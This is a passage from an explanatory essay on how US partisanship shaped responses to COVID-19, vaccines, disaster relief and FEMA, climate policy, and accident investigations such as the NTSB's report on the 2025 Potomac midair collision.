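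A governor's first message raised the typical time at home by about 10 minutes a day, roughly as much as a legal order did. The increase was 21.2 minutes in counties that voted for Hillary Clinton in 2016 and 10 minutes in those that voted for Trump. Almost all of this difference came from states with Republican governors, where a message added 28.6 minutes in the median Democratic county and 3.7 in the median Republican county. In states with Democratic governors, the increase was about the same in both kinds of county.

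Grossman and colleagues suggest that Democrats found a warning more credible when it came from a Republican who had nothing to gain from agreeing with them. Republicans had less reason to treat their governor's warning as the party's position because Trump and conservative media were playing down the danger. Conservative politicians accepted gun restrictions from their own leader in Florida's 2018 law and Australia's 1996 ban, but a governor's endorsement seems to matter less to the party's voters when a more prominent leader contradicts it.

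The study covers one month and cannot show whether people had seen the tweets or heard the same advice elsewhere. It also can't separate the effect of Trump's messages from other differences between Republican and Democratic counties in the same state. Three studies cited by Allcott and colleagues provide better evidence about the media, using near-random differences in people's exposure to news. They found that people distanced less if they were exposed to sources that described the virus as less dangerous.

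### Vaccines and excess deaths

Vaccines were at first a Republican success. Trump's administration launched Operation Warp Speed, a program that paid companies to develop and manufacture them quickly. *Partisan Differences in Legislators’ Discussion of Vaccination on Twitter* examined 14,519 tweets by state and federal legislators from February to December 11, 2020, the day the government authorized the first vaccine. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to write about innovation and "record time". Some of the most prominent doubts came from Democrats. Kamala Harris, then their vice-presidential candidate, said in October that she would take a vaccine if doctors recommended it but not on Trump's word.

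The parties' positions changed after Joe Biden became president in January 2021. Republican politicians increasingly spoke about personal choice, and in September Biden announced that large employers would have to require vaccination or regular testing. Every Senate Republican and two Democrats voted to overturn the rule, and the Supreme Court blocked it in January 2022. Trump continued to recommend the vaccines, but supporters booed him for it at a rally in Alabama in August 2021. Even a leader with unusually loyal voters evidently has limited influence over them when other conservatives say the opposite.

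Wallace, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Schwartz (2023), in *Excess Death Rates for Republican and Democratic Registered Voters*, looked for a resulting difference in deaths. They linked records of 538,159 people aged 25 or older who died in Florida and Ohio from 2018 to 2021 to voter files from 2017. Using deaths in 2018 and 2019, they estimated how many people in each county, party and age group would have died without the pandemic. The excess death rate is

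(observed deaths − expected deaths) / expected deaths.

If 100 deaths were expected and 120 people died, the excess death rate is 20 percent. The researchers measured each group against its own past because some groups always have higher death rates. They then compared Republicans and Democrats of similar age, in the same state and in the same week.

| Period | Republican excess deaths | Democratic excess deaths | Adjusted gap |
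|---|---|---|---|
| Before all adults could get a vaccine | 19.4% | 18.8% | −0.9 points |
| After all adults could get a vaccine | 25.8% | 18.1% | 7.7 points |

The first gap in excess deaths is too small to distinguish from zero, while the 95 percent interval for the second runs from 6.0 to 9.3 points. Timing is the strongest reason to suspect that differences in vaccination contributed to the second gap, because differences in distancing had been visible for a year without producing a clear difference in excess deaths among these voters. The second gap was also largest in counties with low vaccination rates.

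The study by Wallace and colleagues did not record anyone's vaccination status. They acknowledge that party affiliation might reflect differences in illness, income or health insurance, and that these differences could have mattered more once the Delta variant arrived in 2021. The gap in excess deaths between Republicans and Democrats came mostly from Ohio. Over the whole pandemic period, Florida's Republicans did not have significantly higher excess deaths than its Democrats, and among people aged 65 to 74 in the two states, Democrats fared worse than Republicans. An earlier draft, *Excess Death Rates for Republicans and Democrats During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, put the gap after vaccines became available at 10.4 percentage points, so its size depends partly on the method.

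*The political polarization of health outcomes in the USA*, a separate study using a long-running national survey, suggests that the pattern extended beyond two states. It found that political views became more closely linked to health during the 2010s, but their link to mortality became consistently significant only after 2020.

### Canada, Brazil and a seven-country experiment

Canada faced the virus at nearly the same time as the United States but without the early partisan division. *A Rare Moment of Cross-Partisan Consensus* (Merkley, Bridgman and colleagues, 2020) examines 1,260 tweets about COVID-19 that members of the Canadian Parliament sent between January and late March 2020. None suggested that fears were exaggerated, and members of all three parties studied promoted distancing and hand-washing in roughly equal proportions.

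The Canadian public was similarly united. In a survey of 2,499 Canadians in early April, supporters of the Liberals, Conservatives and New Democrats did not differ significantly in how serious they thought the pandemic was or in how much they distanced, after controls for demographics and ideology. Across 87 municipalities, searches for "coronavirus" were no less common in the more Conservative ones. Controlling for ideology could hide some of the difference between parties, because right-wing respondents were somewhat less worried, scoring 0.71 on a 0–1 scale of concern compared with 0.87 for left-wing respondents. But Merkley and colleagues report that party differences were very small even without controls.

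Canada's consensus fits the theory that people follow their leaders, although one country is not enough to prove it. The consensus also broke down during the pandemic. By early 2022 truckers were blockading central Ottawa over vaccine mandates, and Conservatives voted against the emergency powers the Liberal government used to remove them. In Brazil, by contrast, President Jair Bolsonaro dismissed the danger from the beginning. *Presidential election results in 2018-2022 and its association with excess mortality* (Lima, Costa and colleagues, 2024) found higher peaks of excess deaths in municipalities that gave him a larger share of the vote.

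Experiments can isolate the effect of leaders' endorsements, because researchers can attribute the same policy to different people. *Politicians polarize and experts depolarize public support for COVID-19 management policies* (Flores, Cole and colleagues, 2022) reports such an experiment, conducted in August 2020 with 12,955 people in Brazil, Israel, Italy, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each participant read one of two plans. The first put public health first, with an 18-month lockdown, and the second emphasized economic recovery, with fewer restrictions for six months. The researchers attributed the plan to liberal politicians, conservative politicians, a coalition of both, or nonpartisan experts. Participants rated it from −3 (strongly oppose) to +3 (strongly support).

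| Who proposed the plan | Average support |
|---|---|
| Politicians from the participant's own side | 1.00 |
| Nonpartisan experts | 0.99 |
| A bipartisan coalition | 0.93 |
| Politicians from the other side | 0.66 |

Experts and coalitions won about as much support from participants as politicians from their own party did. They raised overall support because they did not alienate people in the other party. A government can therefore share credit with the opposition without losing the approval of its own supporters.

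Support differed modestly, by about a third of a point, depending on whether a participant's own side or the other side proposed the plan. Support for the public health plan was more than three-quarters of a point higher than for the economic one. The polarizing effect was not significantly larger in the United States than elsewhere, but it was larger than average in Sweden and Italy and close to zero in the United Kingdom.

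The effects were much larger when Flores and colleagues surveyed 2,463 of the Americans again around the November 2020 election. They asked whether to share vaccines with other countries, and the politicians included Trump and Biden. Democrats rated a plan at 1.13 if it came from Biden's side and −0.15 if it came from Trump's. Republicans rated it at 1.36 if it came from their own side and −0.05 if it came from the other. Plans from experts and from a bipartisan coalition again had broader support than plans from either party alone.

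A single sentence from an unnamed Republican had no effect in the 2024 experiment on mass shootings. Pandemic policy was newer, and naming well-known politicians probably strengthened the cue. But participants in both experiments saw an endorsement without the weeks of criticism that would follow a real one. Experts would also lose their advantage if people came to see them as allies of one party. Flores and colleagues warn that conservatives' trust in experts had already begun to erode.

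### The argument from costs and liberty

Critics of pandemic restrictions argue that party loyalty alone does not explain the Republican position. Closing a restaurant in a county with few infections could take away its owner's livelihood while preventing little illness. School closures harmed children, who faced a low risk from the virus. Denmark reopened its primary schools in April 2020, while many American schools stayed closed for a year. People who agree on the facts may still disagree about how much liberty to give up for a given reduction in risk.

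Polarization could also discourage reasonable dissent. An essay in Tablet argues that scientists who questioned school closures risked being labeled right-wing or "anti-science", so some kept silent. If so, experts may have agreed less than they appeared to, and Democrats too may have based their views on schools on party cues rather than evidence.

Some behavior fits the liberty argument. *Association of Republican partisanship with US citizens' mobility* (Barbalat and Franck, 2022) found that Republican partisanship was associated with more movement as rules became stricter but less movement as deaths rose. People who object to orders but still respond to danger would behave this way. But Clinton and colleagues found little sign that Republicans became more careful as local conditions worsened.

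Other evidence suggests that costs and values explain only part of the divide. *Political Beliefs and Legitimacy of Government Restrictions During the COVID-19 Pandemic* describes a survey of 6,383 Americans in which party predicted support for restrictions better than losing a job or wages did. If economic hardship had been the main reason for opposition, it should have predicted people's views more strongly. The article attributes the divide to real differences in values that leaders' messages then reinforced.

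Democrats and Republicans also disagreed about facts. In early April 2020, Allcott and colleagues asked people to predict how many new cases the country would confirm that month. Strong Democrats predicted about 231,000 on average and strong Republicans about 174,000. Both groups badly underestimated the true number, which was close to 900,000. People sometimes answer political questions in a way that flatters their party, and paying them for accuracy shrinks the gap between the parties. The researchers offered payment to a random half of the participants and found no such reduction, which suggests that the beliefs were sincere. But only ten people would receive a payment, of up to $100 each, so the average participant stood to gain less than a dollar.

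Research can show that the two parties' supporters held different beliefs about the danger and behaved differently under similar local conditions. It can also estimate the harm a closure did and how many infections it prevented, but it cannot determine how to weigh one against the other. The death records concern only the possible effect of going unvaccinated, not the merits of mandates, and an adult could oppose every mandate and still get vaccinated.

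### Vaccine politics in 2025 and 2026

The disagreement has since spread from COVID-19 vaccines to much older ones. In Pew's 2019 survey, 86 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans said public schools should require healthy children to have the measles vaccine. By late 2025, support was about the same among Democrats but had fallen to around half among Republicans, widening the partisan gap from 7 points to more than 30.

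After Trump returned to office in 2025, the disagreement shaped federal policy. In February the Senate voted 52–48 to confirm Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, as health secretary. Mitch McConnell, who had polio as a child, was the only Republican to vote against him. In June Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the government on vaccines, and in August the health department canceled nearly $500 million of research on vaccines that use mRNA, the technology behind the most widely used COVID-19 shots. Trump still described Operation Warp Speed as a great achievement.

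States then began to follow different advice. In September 2025 California, Oregon and Washington, all led by Democrats, formed an alliance to issue their own vaccine recommendations, and Hawaii soon joined. The same week, Florida's Republican administration announced that it wanted to end all of the state's vaccine mandates, including those for schoolchildren. In January 2026 the federal government cut its list of diseases that all children should be vaccinated against to 11, down from 17. The American Academy of Pediatrics published its own, longer schedule and challenged the government's in court. Many Democratic-led states followed the academy's schedule.

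The parties remained divided even when measles gave them a new reason to agree. The United States had more than 2,000 cases in 2025, the most since 1992, and two unvaccinated children died in an outbreak in West Texas. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said the vaccine was the most effective way to prevent the spread of measles, but he also called vaccination a personal choice and promoted vitamin A as a treatment.

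## Hurricanes, floods and wildfires in a changing climate

After storms, floods and wildfires, both parties usually want to help the victims. They are more likely to disagree over which officials to blame, and they have moved furthest apart over whether climate change requires new laws. Since 2013, and especially since 2024, they have also fought over relief.

### How disaster relief passes

Under the Stafford Act of 1988, a governor whose state cannot cope with a disaster asks the president to declare a major disaster. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) estimates the damage and compares it with a threshold that rises with the state's population, but the president decides and may ignore the threshold. A declaration releases money that Congress has already set aside. After the largest disasters, that money runs short and Congress passes a special spending bill.

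These bills usually pass easily, partly because members whose states are safe this year may need help next year.

| Relief bill | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Katrina, September 2005 (second bill) | 410–11 | 97–0 |
| Hurricane Sandy, January 2013 | 241–180 | 62–36 |
| Hurricane Harvey, September 2017 (final bill) | 316–90 | 80–17 |
| Hurricane Helene and other disasters, December 2024 | 366–34 | 85–11 |

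Hurricane Sandy is the exception to partisan polarization over disaster responses. It hit New Jersey and New York on October 29, 2012, a week before a presidential election, but the public did not divide over how President Barack Obama handled it. Sheagley, Chen and Farhart (2015) cite a poll from the day after the storm hit in which 78 percent of respondents rated Obama's response favorably, a share that must have included many Republicans.

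Congress divided over the cost of Hurricane Sandy relief. On January 1, 2013, House Republican leaders canceled a vote on relief, which angered Republicans from the damaged states, including New Jersey governor Chris Christie. When the House took up a $50.5 billion bill two weeks later, conservatives proposed an amendment to pay for $17 billion of it by cutting other programs, which failed 162–258. Democrats then voted 192–1 for the bill and Republicans 179–49 against it, a gap in support of 78 percentage points. In the Senate, the bill needed 60 votes and received 62.

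Opponents of the Sandy bill said they wanted to help the victims but that it added to the national debt and paid for projects unrelated to the emergency. Some were consistent. In 2017 all 90 House votes against the final Harvey bill, which also raised the federal borrowing limit, came from Republicans, including four from Texas, which Harvey had just flooded. But Senator Ted Cruz of Texas voted against the Sandy bill and for the Harvey one, so local interest mattered too.

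### FEMA as a political target

Hurricane Helene killed about 250 people in September 2024, less than six weeks before a presidential election. Donald Trump falsely claimed that the Biden administration had spent FEMA's disaster money on housing for migrants, which Congress had funded separately. Other rumors held that survivors could get only $750, which was the amount of a first payment for food and other urgent needs. Chuck Edwards, a Republican who represented much of the damaged part of North Carolina in Congress, published a list of corrections. FEMA still paused some door-to-door visits there after reports of threats against its staff.

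A few weeks later, conservatives had some evidence for their suspicion of FEMA. After Hurricane Milton, one of the agency's supervisors in Florida had told workers to skip houses with Trump signs. FEMA fired the supervisor, and politicians in both parties condemned the instruction.

After the Los Angeles fires of January 2025 killed about 30 people and destroyed more than 16,000 buildings, Republicans and Democrats disagreed over whether federal aid should come with conditions. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, said Congress should probably attach conditions because California's leaders had mismanaged water and forests. Trump, who took office that month, wanted the state to change its water policy and require identification from voters. Supporters of conditions argued that federal taxpayers should not pay to rebuild under policies that had made the damage worse. Rules on forest clearance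 would fit that argument, but voter identification is unrelated to fire. Democrats replied that Congress had not demanded policy changes from Republican states after hurricanes. A year after the fires, Congress had not voted on California's request for tens of billions of dollars in long-term aid.

The flood that struck central Texas on July 4, 2025, killed more than 130 people, including 27 campers and counselors at a girls' summer camp. Trump declared a major disaster two days later. Democrats asked whether the administration's staff cuts had weakened the National Weather Service. One senior post in the local office was vacant, but the office had extra forecasters on duty that night and issued warnings hours before the worst flooding. Democrats also criticized a rule requiring the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, to approve any spending above $100,000. News reports said the rule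 had delayed FEMA's rescue teams, but Noem denied this.

A bill to improve local emergency warnings died in the Texas senate that spring, before the flood. One state representative from the flooded area, who had voted against the bill, said after the flood that he would probably vote differently. By September the Republican legislature had passed laws that required sirens in flood-prone areas and kept camp cabins out of floodplains. Members could support both laws without agreeing on whether climate change had made the rain heavier.

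Early in 2025 Trump suggested abolishing FEMA and appointed a council to review it. In May the administration fired the agency's acting head, Cameron Hamilton, a day after he told Congress that eliminating FEMA would not serve the public. Hersher (2026) reports in *Inside the failed mission to eliminate FEMA* that Hamilton's successor, David Richardson, tried to shrink the agency drastically but now says the administration has abandoned the goal of closing it. Trump later nominated Hamilton to run FEMA permanently, and the Senate confirmed him in August 2026, largely along party lines, in a single vote on 74 nominees. By June 2026 FEMA had lost 22 percent of its staff since Trump's return, according to Frank (2026) in *FEMA overhaul now likely as agency gets new leader backed by Congress*.

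The review council's report, published in May 2026, proposed faster payments but a higher damage threshold, so that only the worst disasters would qualify. Hamilton told state officials in October that states must build up their own reserves and handle most disasters themselves (Williams 2026, *FEMA Chief Tells States*). The case for giving states more responsibility is not partisan. FEMA has long spent money on events that cause only a few million dollars of damage, and a state that expects federal money has less reason to save or prepare. Under Obama, FEMA considered a similar idea in 2016, a "deductible" that states would pay before receiving aid. Richardson (2026) argues in *Last Chance* that states have come to treat Washington as their first source of money, though he expects the current plan to fail because officials fear the headlines that would follow staff cuts.

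The case against the FEMA overhaul is that it would limit survivors' access to aid and shift the burden to state and local agencies, according to an analysis described in CBS News' *New analysis warns FEMA overhaul would make disaster aid harder to access* (2026). States also need to know in advance what they will have to cover, but Brown (2026) found in *FEMA's future looks clearer. Disaster aid is still uncertain* that the administration's approach had left them unsure what support to expect.

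Members of both parties in Congress have worked together on FEMA reform. In September 2025, a House committee voted 57–3 to approve the FEMA Act, which would take the agency out of the Department of Homeland Security and have it report directly to the president. Supporters testified in July 2026 that the bill would make it easier for survivors and local governments to get assistance, according to *FEMA overhaul proposal spotlighted by bipartisan lawmakers* (Newhouse, 2026). The vote suggests that division over FEMA comes more from the White House's decisions than from disagreement in Congress about what the agency should do.

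### Whether disaster declarations follow party lines

*Trump is taking longer to approve disaster aid, denying Democratic states more* (ABC News, 2026) reports an Associated Press comparison of Trump's decisions on states' disaster aid requests with those of every president since 1989. Since returning to office, Trump had approved about 65 requests and denied more than two dozen. He had denied a larger share of requests than any other president in the data. In *Trump denies disaster aid for four Democratic-led states*, Frank (2026) reports POLITICO's comparison of states where one party held the governorship and both Senate seats.

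| Requests approved | Democratic | Republican |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's second term, by governor's party | About 60% | 80% |
| Trump's second term, by state's 2024 vote | Under 50% | Over 75% |
| Trump's second term, by party of governor and both senators | 23% | 89% |
| Obama's second term, by governor's party | 87% | 79% |

The gap grows as the definition of a Democratic state becomes stricter. Obama approved the same share of requests from states that had voted for him as from states that had voted against him, and in his first term Trump approved more from states that had opposed him. A fixed bias in how FEMA measures damage therefore cannot easily explain the recent pattern.

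Approval rates alone don't prove favoritism, because Democratic states might have submitted weaker requests. Decisions in July 2026 offer a better comparison. Trump rejected $227 million in requests from New York, New Jersey, Massachusetts and Rhode Island for aid after a February snowstorm. FEMA had documented $84.4 million of eligible damage in New Jersey, where the threshold was about $18.5 million, and damage in Rhode Island was roughly ten times that state's threshold. Two days earlier, Trump had approved 11 requests for less damaging events, including one from Louisiana that barely met its threshold.

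The White House denies that politics plays any part and says that Trump reviews requests more thoroughly than earlier presidents did. FEMA said that eastern states should expect snowstorms and that only "genuinely extraordinary" ones qualify. That is a coherent reason to treat snowstorms differently from tropical storms, although Congress had written in January that snowstorms "shall be eligible". The July approvals also included Wisconsin and Michigan, which have Democratic governors but voted for Trump in 2024. This fits the finding that approvals differ more by a state's presidential vote than by its governor's party.

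Politics also influenced disaster aid under earlier presidents. A 2003 study by Thomas Garrett and Russell Sobel attributed nearly half of FEMA's relief payments to political considerations rather than need. But presidents have usually had an interest in helping competitive states, whichever party governed them. Denying aid to states that a president cannot win is a different strategy, and it weakens the expectation of mutual help that has made relief bills easy to pass.

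### Blame for Hurricane Katrina

Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005 and killed about 1,400 people. Responsibility was hard to sort out because the city's mayor and Louisiana's governor were Democrats, while Republicans ran the federal government. In *Attributing Blame*, Malhotra and Kuo (2008) used this confusion to test how people assign blame. They asked respondents to rank seven public officials by how much each deserved blame for the deaths and damage. Some respondents saw the officials' parties, some saw their job titles, and some saw both. START's *Assigning Blame* (2006) reports that the researchers surveyed 397 American adults in May 2006.

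Party labels led people to blame officials of the opposite party. Job titles reduced this effect and led people to more principled judgments based on each official's responsibilities.

Malhotra (2008), in *Partisan Polarization and Blame Attribution in a Federal System*, found that Democrats and Republicans changed their assignment of blame in the same direction when they learned the officials' jobs. Republicans generally prefer to leave more to the states and Democrats to the federal government, so the study tested whether learning who worked at which level would drive them further apart.

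The sample was small once the researchers had divided it between versions of the question, and nearly all respondents already knew President George W. Bush's party without a label. Information about responsibility probably helps most with less famous officials, such as the head of a state emergency agency. Outside an experiment, people also receive this information alongside politicians' attempts to shift blame. After Katrina, national politicians blamed Louisiana's government for failing to ask for help. People who followed the coverage closely were more likely to accept this account, and the effect was strongest among Republicans.

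### Why governments underinvest in preparedness

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that voters do not reward governments for preventing disaster damage, which weakens the case that blame after a disaster is useful. The study combined presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness in 3,141 counties. Relief consisted mostly of direct payments, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops. Preparedness included flood protection, firefighter training and earthquake planning.

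In simplified form, their model of the president's party's vote V in county c at election e is

V(c,e) = a(c) + t(e) + r × relief(c,e) + p × preparedness(c,e) + other factors.

The term a(c) accounts for whatever is constant about a county, such as a long habit of voting Republican, and t(e) accounts for whatever affected the whole country in that election. With those accounted for, r and p measure whether the president's party did better than usual in places that had received more relief or preparedness money. It did for relief, so r is positive, but Healy and Malhotra found no effect on average for preparedness, so p is close to zero.

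They estimate that each dollar of preparedness spending prevented an average of more than $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in total. An additional dollar might prevent less, since governments may already have built the most useful flood defenses. Even so, a return far above one dollar suggests the country spends too little on prevention. From 1985 to 2010, only 3 percent of federal disaster spending went to preparedness, according to WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021).

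Healy and Malhotra list several possible reasons for voters' indifference to disaster prevention. A relief check goes to one household, while a levee protects everyone behind it. Reporters cover rescues more than drainage works. A project's benefits may also come years after the president who funded it has left office, and people cannot see the damage it prevented.

Surveys are more encouraging. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarizes research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), who argue that legislators underestimate public interest in preparedness. WashU likewise reports that opponents of preparedness spending lack information about its benefits, not experience of disasters. These findings are compatible with the election results, because a voter may favor flood defenses when asked about them in a survey and still never learn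 that the government built any.

Presidents of both parties have this incentive because relief gains them votes, but prevention can still become a partisan dispute. In 2018 Trump signed a law that led FEMA to create a grant program for projects such as storm drains and tornado shelters. His second administration canceled the program in April 2025, calling it wasteful and political. A group of mostly Democratic-led states sued, and in December a federal judge ruled the cancellation unlawful.

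### How climate change divided the parties

A climate law requires more sacrifice than a levee does because it imposes costs now, often on people far from the disaster, while its benefits come decades later and are spread across the world.

The parties' positions on climate change were initially fairly close. During the 1988 presidential campaign, George H. W. Bush promised to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". In 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 against joining any climate treaty that would seriously harm the economy or exempt developing countries, so both parties had doubts about the cost. Around that time, about half of each party's supporters told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats and two-fifths of Republicans thought so.

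Congress also divided along party lines. In 2009 the House voted 219–212 to pass a bill limiting emissions, with eight Republicans in favor, but the bill never got the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. Democrats passed large subsidies for clean energy in 2022 through budget reconciliation, without any Republican votes, and Republicans used the same procedure to cut them back in 2025. Because the subsidies had passed without Republican support, they were easier to reverse once Republicans controlled Congress.

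In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) studied why many Republicans doubt climate change. They used nearly 200 opinion polls to measure climate skepticism from 1986 to 2014, and a computer analysis of news coverage to measure the messages people were hearing. Skepticism, including among Republicans, changed with cues from party leaders, and cues from Democrats mattered most. They think many Republicans formed their position by hearing what prominent Democrats believed and rejecting it.

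Two trends can move together without one causing the other, so Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans. The results further supported the idea that party cues influence skepticism. This need not conflict with the experiments in which Guess and Coppock found no backlash against unwelcome evidence, because people may accept a fact from a neutral source but resist it when it comes from a political opponent.

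Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that conservatives who followed the news more closely were more skeptical about climate change but not about evolution, which politicians talk about less. If conservatives simply distrusted science, following the news should have affected their views on both subjects in the same way.

An alternative explanation is that Republicans dislike the remedies. In *Solution Aversion* (2014), Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay told some participants that the answer to climate change was government regulation and others that it was the free market. Republicans were far more willing to accept scientists' temperature forecasts in the free-market version. This suggests that the content of a policy matters as well as its sponsor, though the two are hard to separate because Democrats have proposed most of the regulation.

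Disasters can bring the dispute back into the news. *Time to Wake Up* (2021) examines speeches in Congress from 1996 to 2015 and finds that debate on climate change responded to news stories and outside events, "both for better and for worse". If Merkley and Stecula are right, a Democratic senator who calls for a climate bill the day after a hurricane may persuade Democrats but put off the Republicans whose votes the bill needs.

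### Whether experience narrows the gap

Living through a disaster might change people's minds about climate change even when politicians can't. Peter Howe and colleagues reviewed 73 papers on this question in *How Will Climate Change Shape Climate Opinion?* (2019) and found mixed evidence. Some papers supported a weak effect of local temperature and extreme weather, but the papers measured weather and opinion in such different ways that their results were hard to compare. A recurring problem is that people who already worry about climate change may be more likely to remember a hot summer as unusual.

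*Wildfire Exposure Increases Pro-Environment Voting within Democratic but Not Republican Areas* (Hazlett and Mildenberger 2020) relied on records of fires and votes instead of people's memories. It used the timing of California's wildfires to compare support for costly, climate-related ballot measures in places with and without a recent fire nearby. Support rose by 5 to 6 percentage points among people who lived within 5 kilometers of a recent fire, and the effect fell to nearly zero beyond 15 kilometers. The effect was concentrated in Democratic areas and almost absent in Republican ones, so fires widened the gap in support between them.

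The study describes places rather than individuals, so it can't show how a Republican in a Democratic neighborhood voted. In *Baptism by Wildfire*, Hui and colleagues (2021) surveyed individual Californians and matched their locations to maps of fires and smoke. They concluded that experience with wildfires may help reduce partisan gaps over climate policy as fires become more frequent.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Hui and colleagues asked people for their opinions, while Hazlett and Mildenberger counted votes on measures that would cost voters money. A Republican who has breathed smoke for a week may support clearing brush or accept that summers are getting hotter, but still vote against a bond or a tax. Votes are the better guide to whether a fire will lead to climate law, and the voting evidence that experience narrows the partisan gap is weak. The effect's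 short range is also an obstacle in Congress, because most of a senator's voters live more than 15 kilometers from even a large fire.

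## Accident boards and bipartisan commissions

After a disaster, politicians often argue about what went wrong before anyone has established the facts. Congress has tried to limit these arguments by giving the investigation to people neither party controls. It created permanent boards to investigate transport and chemical accidents, and has sometimes set up a temporary commission with members from both parties after larger failures, such as the September 11 attacks.

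### How the NTSB stays out of party politics

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates civil aviation accidents in the United States and major accidents on railroads, roads, waterways and pipelines. Congress founded it in 1967 and made it independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975 so that investigators would not work for a department they might have to criticize.

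The president appoints the five members of the National Transportation Safety Board with the Senate's consent. Under the U.S. Code, no more than three may come from the same party, and at least three must have technical expertise in fields such as accident reconstruction or safety engineering. Members serve five-year terms and may stay on until a successor arrives, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006).

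The board looks for the causes of accidents and leaves legal liability to the courts. Federal law bars lawyers from using its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, although courts do admit the factual records its investigators compile. A manufacturer's engineers can therefore discuss a faulty part with the board without its conclusions being used as evidence against their employer in those lawsuits.

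The NTSB needs those engineers because it has only about 400 employees. It invites the airline, the manufacturer, unions and others with relevant knowledge to join an investigation as "parties". They help collect and check facts but may not send lawyers or insurers. They can propose conclusions, but the NTSB's staff write the analysis and the board members vote on it in public.

Companies that have checked the facts of an investigation themselves find it harder to dispute them later, but taking part also gives them a chance to protect themselves. In June 2024 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) cut off Boeing's access to information about the investigation of a door panel that had blown off a 737, because a Boeing executive had discussed the case with reporters.

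The National Transportation Safety Board can only recommend changes. The secretary of transportation must answer each recommendation within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. This weakness probably helps keep the board out of politics, since neither industry nor the parties have much reason to fight over appointments to a body that cannot impose costs on anyone.

### The Chemical Safety Board

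Congress copied much of this design for the Chemical Safety Board, which it created in 1990 to investigate explosions and leaks at industrial plants. That board also has five seats with five-year terms, makes recommendations it can't enforce, and issues conclusions that lawyers can't use in suits for damages. But the law that created it doesn't limit how many members may come from one party, and it doesn't provide for members to stay on until a successor arrives. A more recent bill would set up an AI Safety Board.

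Vacancies have therefore done more damage at the Chemical Safety Board than at the NTSB. From May 2020 until early 2022 the board had only one member, so it could not be bipartisan. That member had to approve its reports alone, and unfinished investigations piled up.

The board costs about $14 million a year. President Donald Trump's first administration repeatedly proposed closing it, but Congress kept funding it. In 2025 the White House proposed closing it by the end of September 2026, saying it duplicated the work of the environmental and workplace safety agencies. Those agencies can write rules, so they could act on their own findings, but they would have to investigate accidents that their own rules or inspectors had failed to prevent.

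The administration still wanted to close the board in June 2026, while the board was investigating accidents in West Virginia, according to the Maui News headline *Trump administration wants to close the watchdog investigating West Virginia's chemical disasters*. A few days earlier, a chemical tank had failed in Longview, Washington, and killed 11 people. *Trump Moved to Eliminate Chemical Safety Board Before Deadly Spill Killed 11* (Ludwig, 2026) cites a poll in which 82 percent of Trump's supporters wanted stronger federal protection from toxic pollution. Those supporters may not have known or cared about the board, but the poll provides no evidence that Republican voters supported the plan to close it.

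### The Washington midair collision

On January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided over the Potomac River as the jet was about to land at Reagan National Airport. All 64 people on the jet and the three soldiers in the helicopter died.

Trump spoke to reporters the next day, before investigators had established a cause. After a moment of silence, he blamed diversity hiring at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which employs air traffic controllers, and criticized former president Joe Biden and former transportation secretary Pete Buttigieg. Buttigieg called Trump "despicable". When a reporter asked how Trump could already know that diversity had played a part, he answered, "Because I have common sense", according to Gomez Licon (2025), in *Trump blames DEI for D.C. plane crash without citing evidence*.

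Trump repeated the charge that day in the *Memorandum on Immediate Assessment of Aviation Safety* (2025), which ordered a review of four years of FAA hiring. It criticized a biographical questionnaire that the FAA had used to screen applicants under President Barack Obama. Rejected applicants had sued over the questionnaire, but PolitiFact found that Biden did not revive it. The FAA's effort to hire people with disabilities, which Trump also blamed, had continued throughout his first term.

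Within a day, supporters of each party had heard a different account from their own leaders. A year later, on January 27, 2026, the NTSB's members approved 74 findings and 50 recommendations, which the agency's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) summarizes.

The FAA had drawn a helicopter route directly beneath the path of landing airliners, with no procedure to keep the two apart. Some helicopter operators wrongly believed that staying below the altitude on their charts would separate them from the airliners. Airline pilots' charts did not show the helicopter routes at all. The FAA had records of repeated close encounters and warnings from its own controllers, but did not act on them. The Army did not monitor flight data from helicopters near major airports, so it did not know how often they flew too high.

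On the night of the accident, a heavy workload made it harder for air traffic control to notice the conflict. The two aircraft were on different radio frequencies, and a blocked transmission kept the helicopter crew from hearing all of an instruction. The jet's collision warning system worked as designed, but it could not give the pilots maneuvering instructions at such a low altitude.

None of these causes concerns diversity hiring. Because of its approach, the board also did not simply name a culprit. The helicopter was flying above its permitted altitude, which AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* lists as a contributing factor, but Mahoning Matters reports that the NTSB did not fault the pilots of either aircraft. In Malhotra and Kuo's experiment on Hurricane Katrina, people relied less on party when they knew what each official was responsible for. A detailed account of who designed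 the route and who ignored the data could have a similar effect, though nobody appears to have tested this for the collision.

### The aviation bills of 2025 and 2026

The main proposal in Congress concerned equipment. Aircraft near busy airports must already carry ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position. A second system, ADS-B In, shows pilots the aircraft around them, including some that ground stations have tracked by radar. The NTSB, which had recommended ADS-B In since 2008, calculated that it could have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision. The Army had also left the helicopter's ADS-B Out off for security reasons, although the helicopter was on a training flight.

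Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, and Maria Cantwell, its senior Democrat, sponsored the ROTOR Act to require ADS-B In and limit the military's exemption from broadcasting. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in December 2025. In February 2026 House leaders brought it up under a fast procedure that requires two-thirds of the vote. The Pentagon had just withdrawn its support, citing costs and security. The bill won a majority but fell short of two-thirds.

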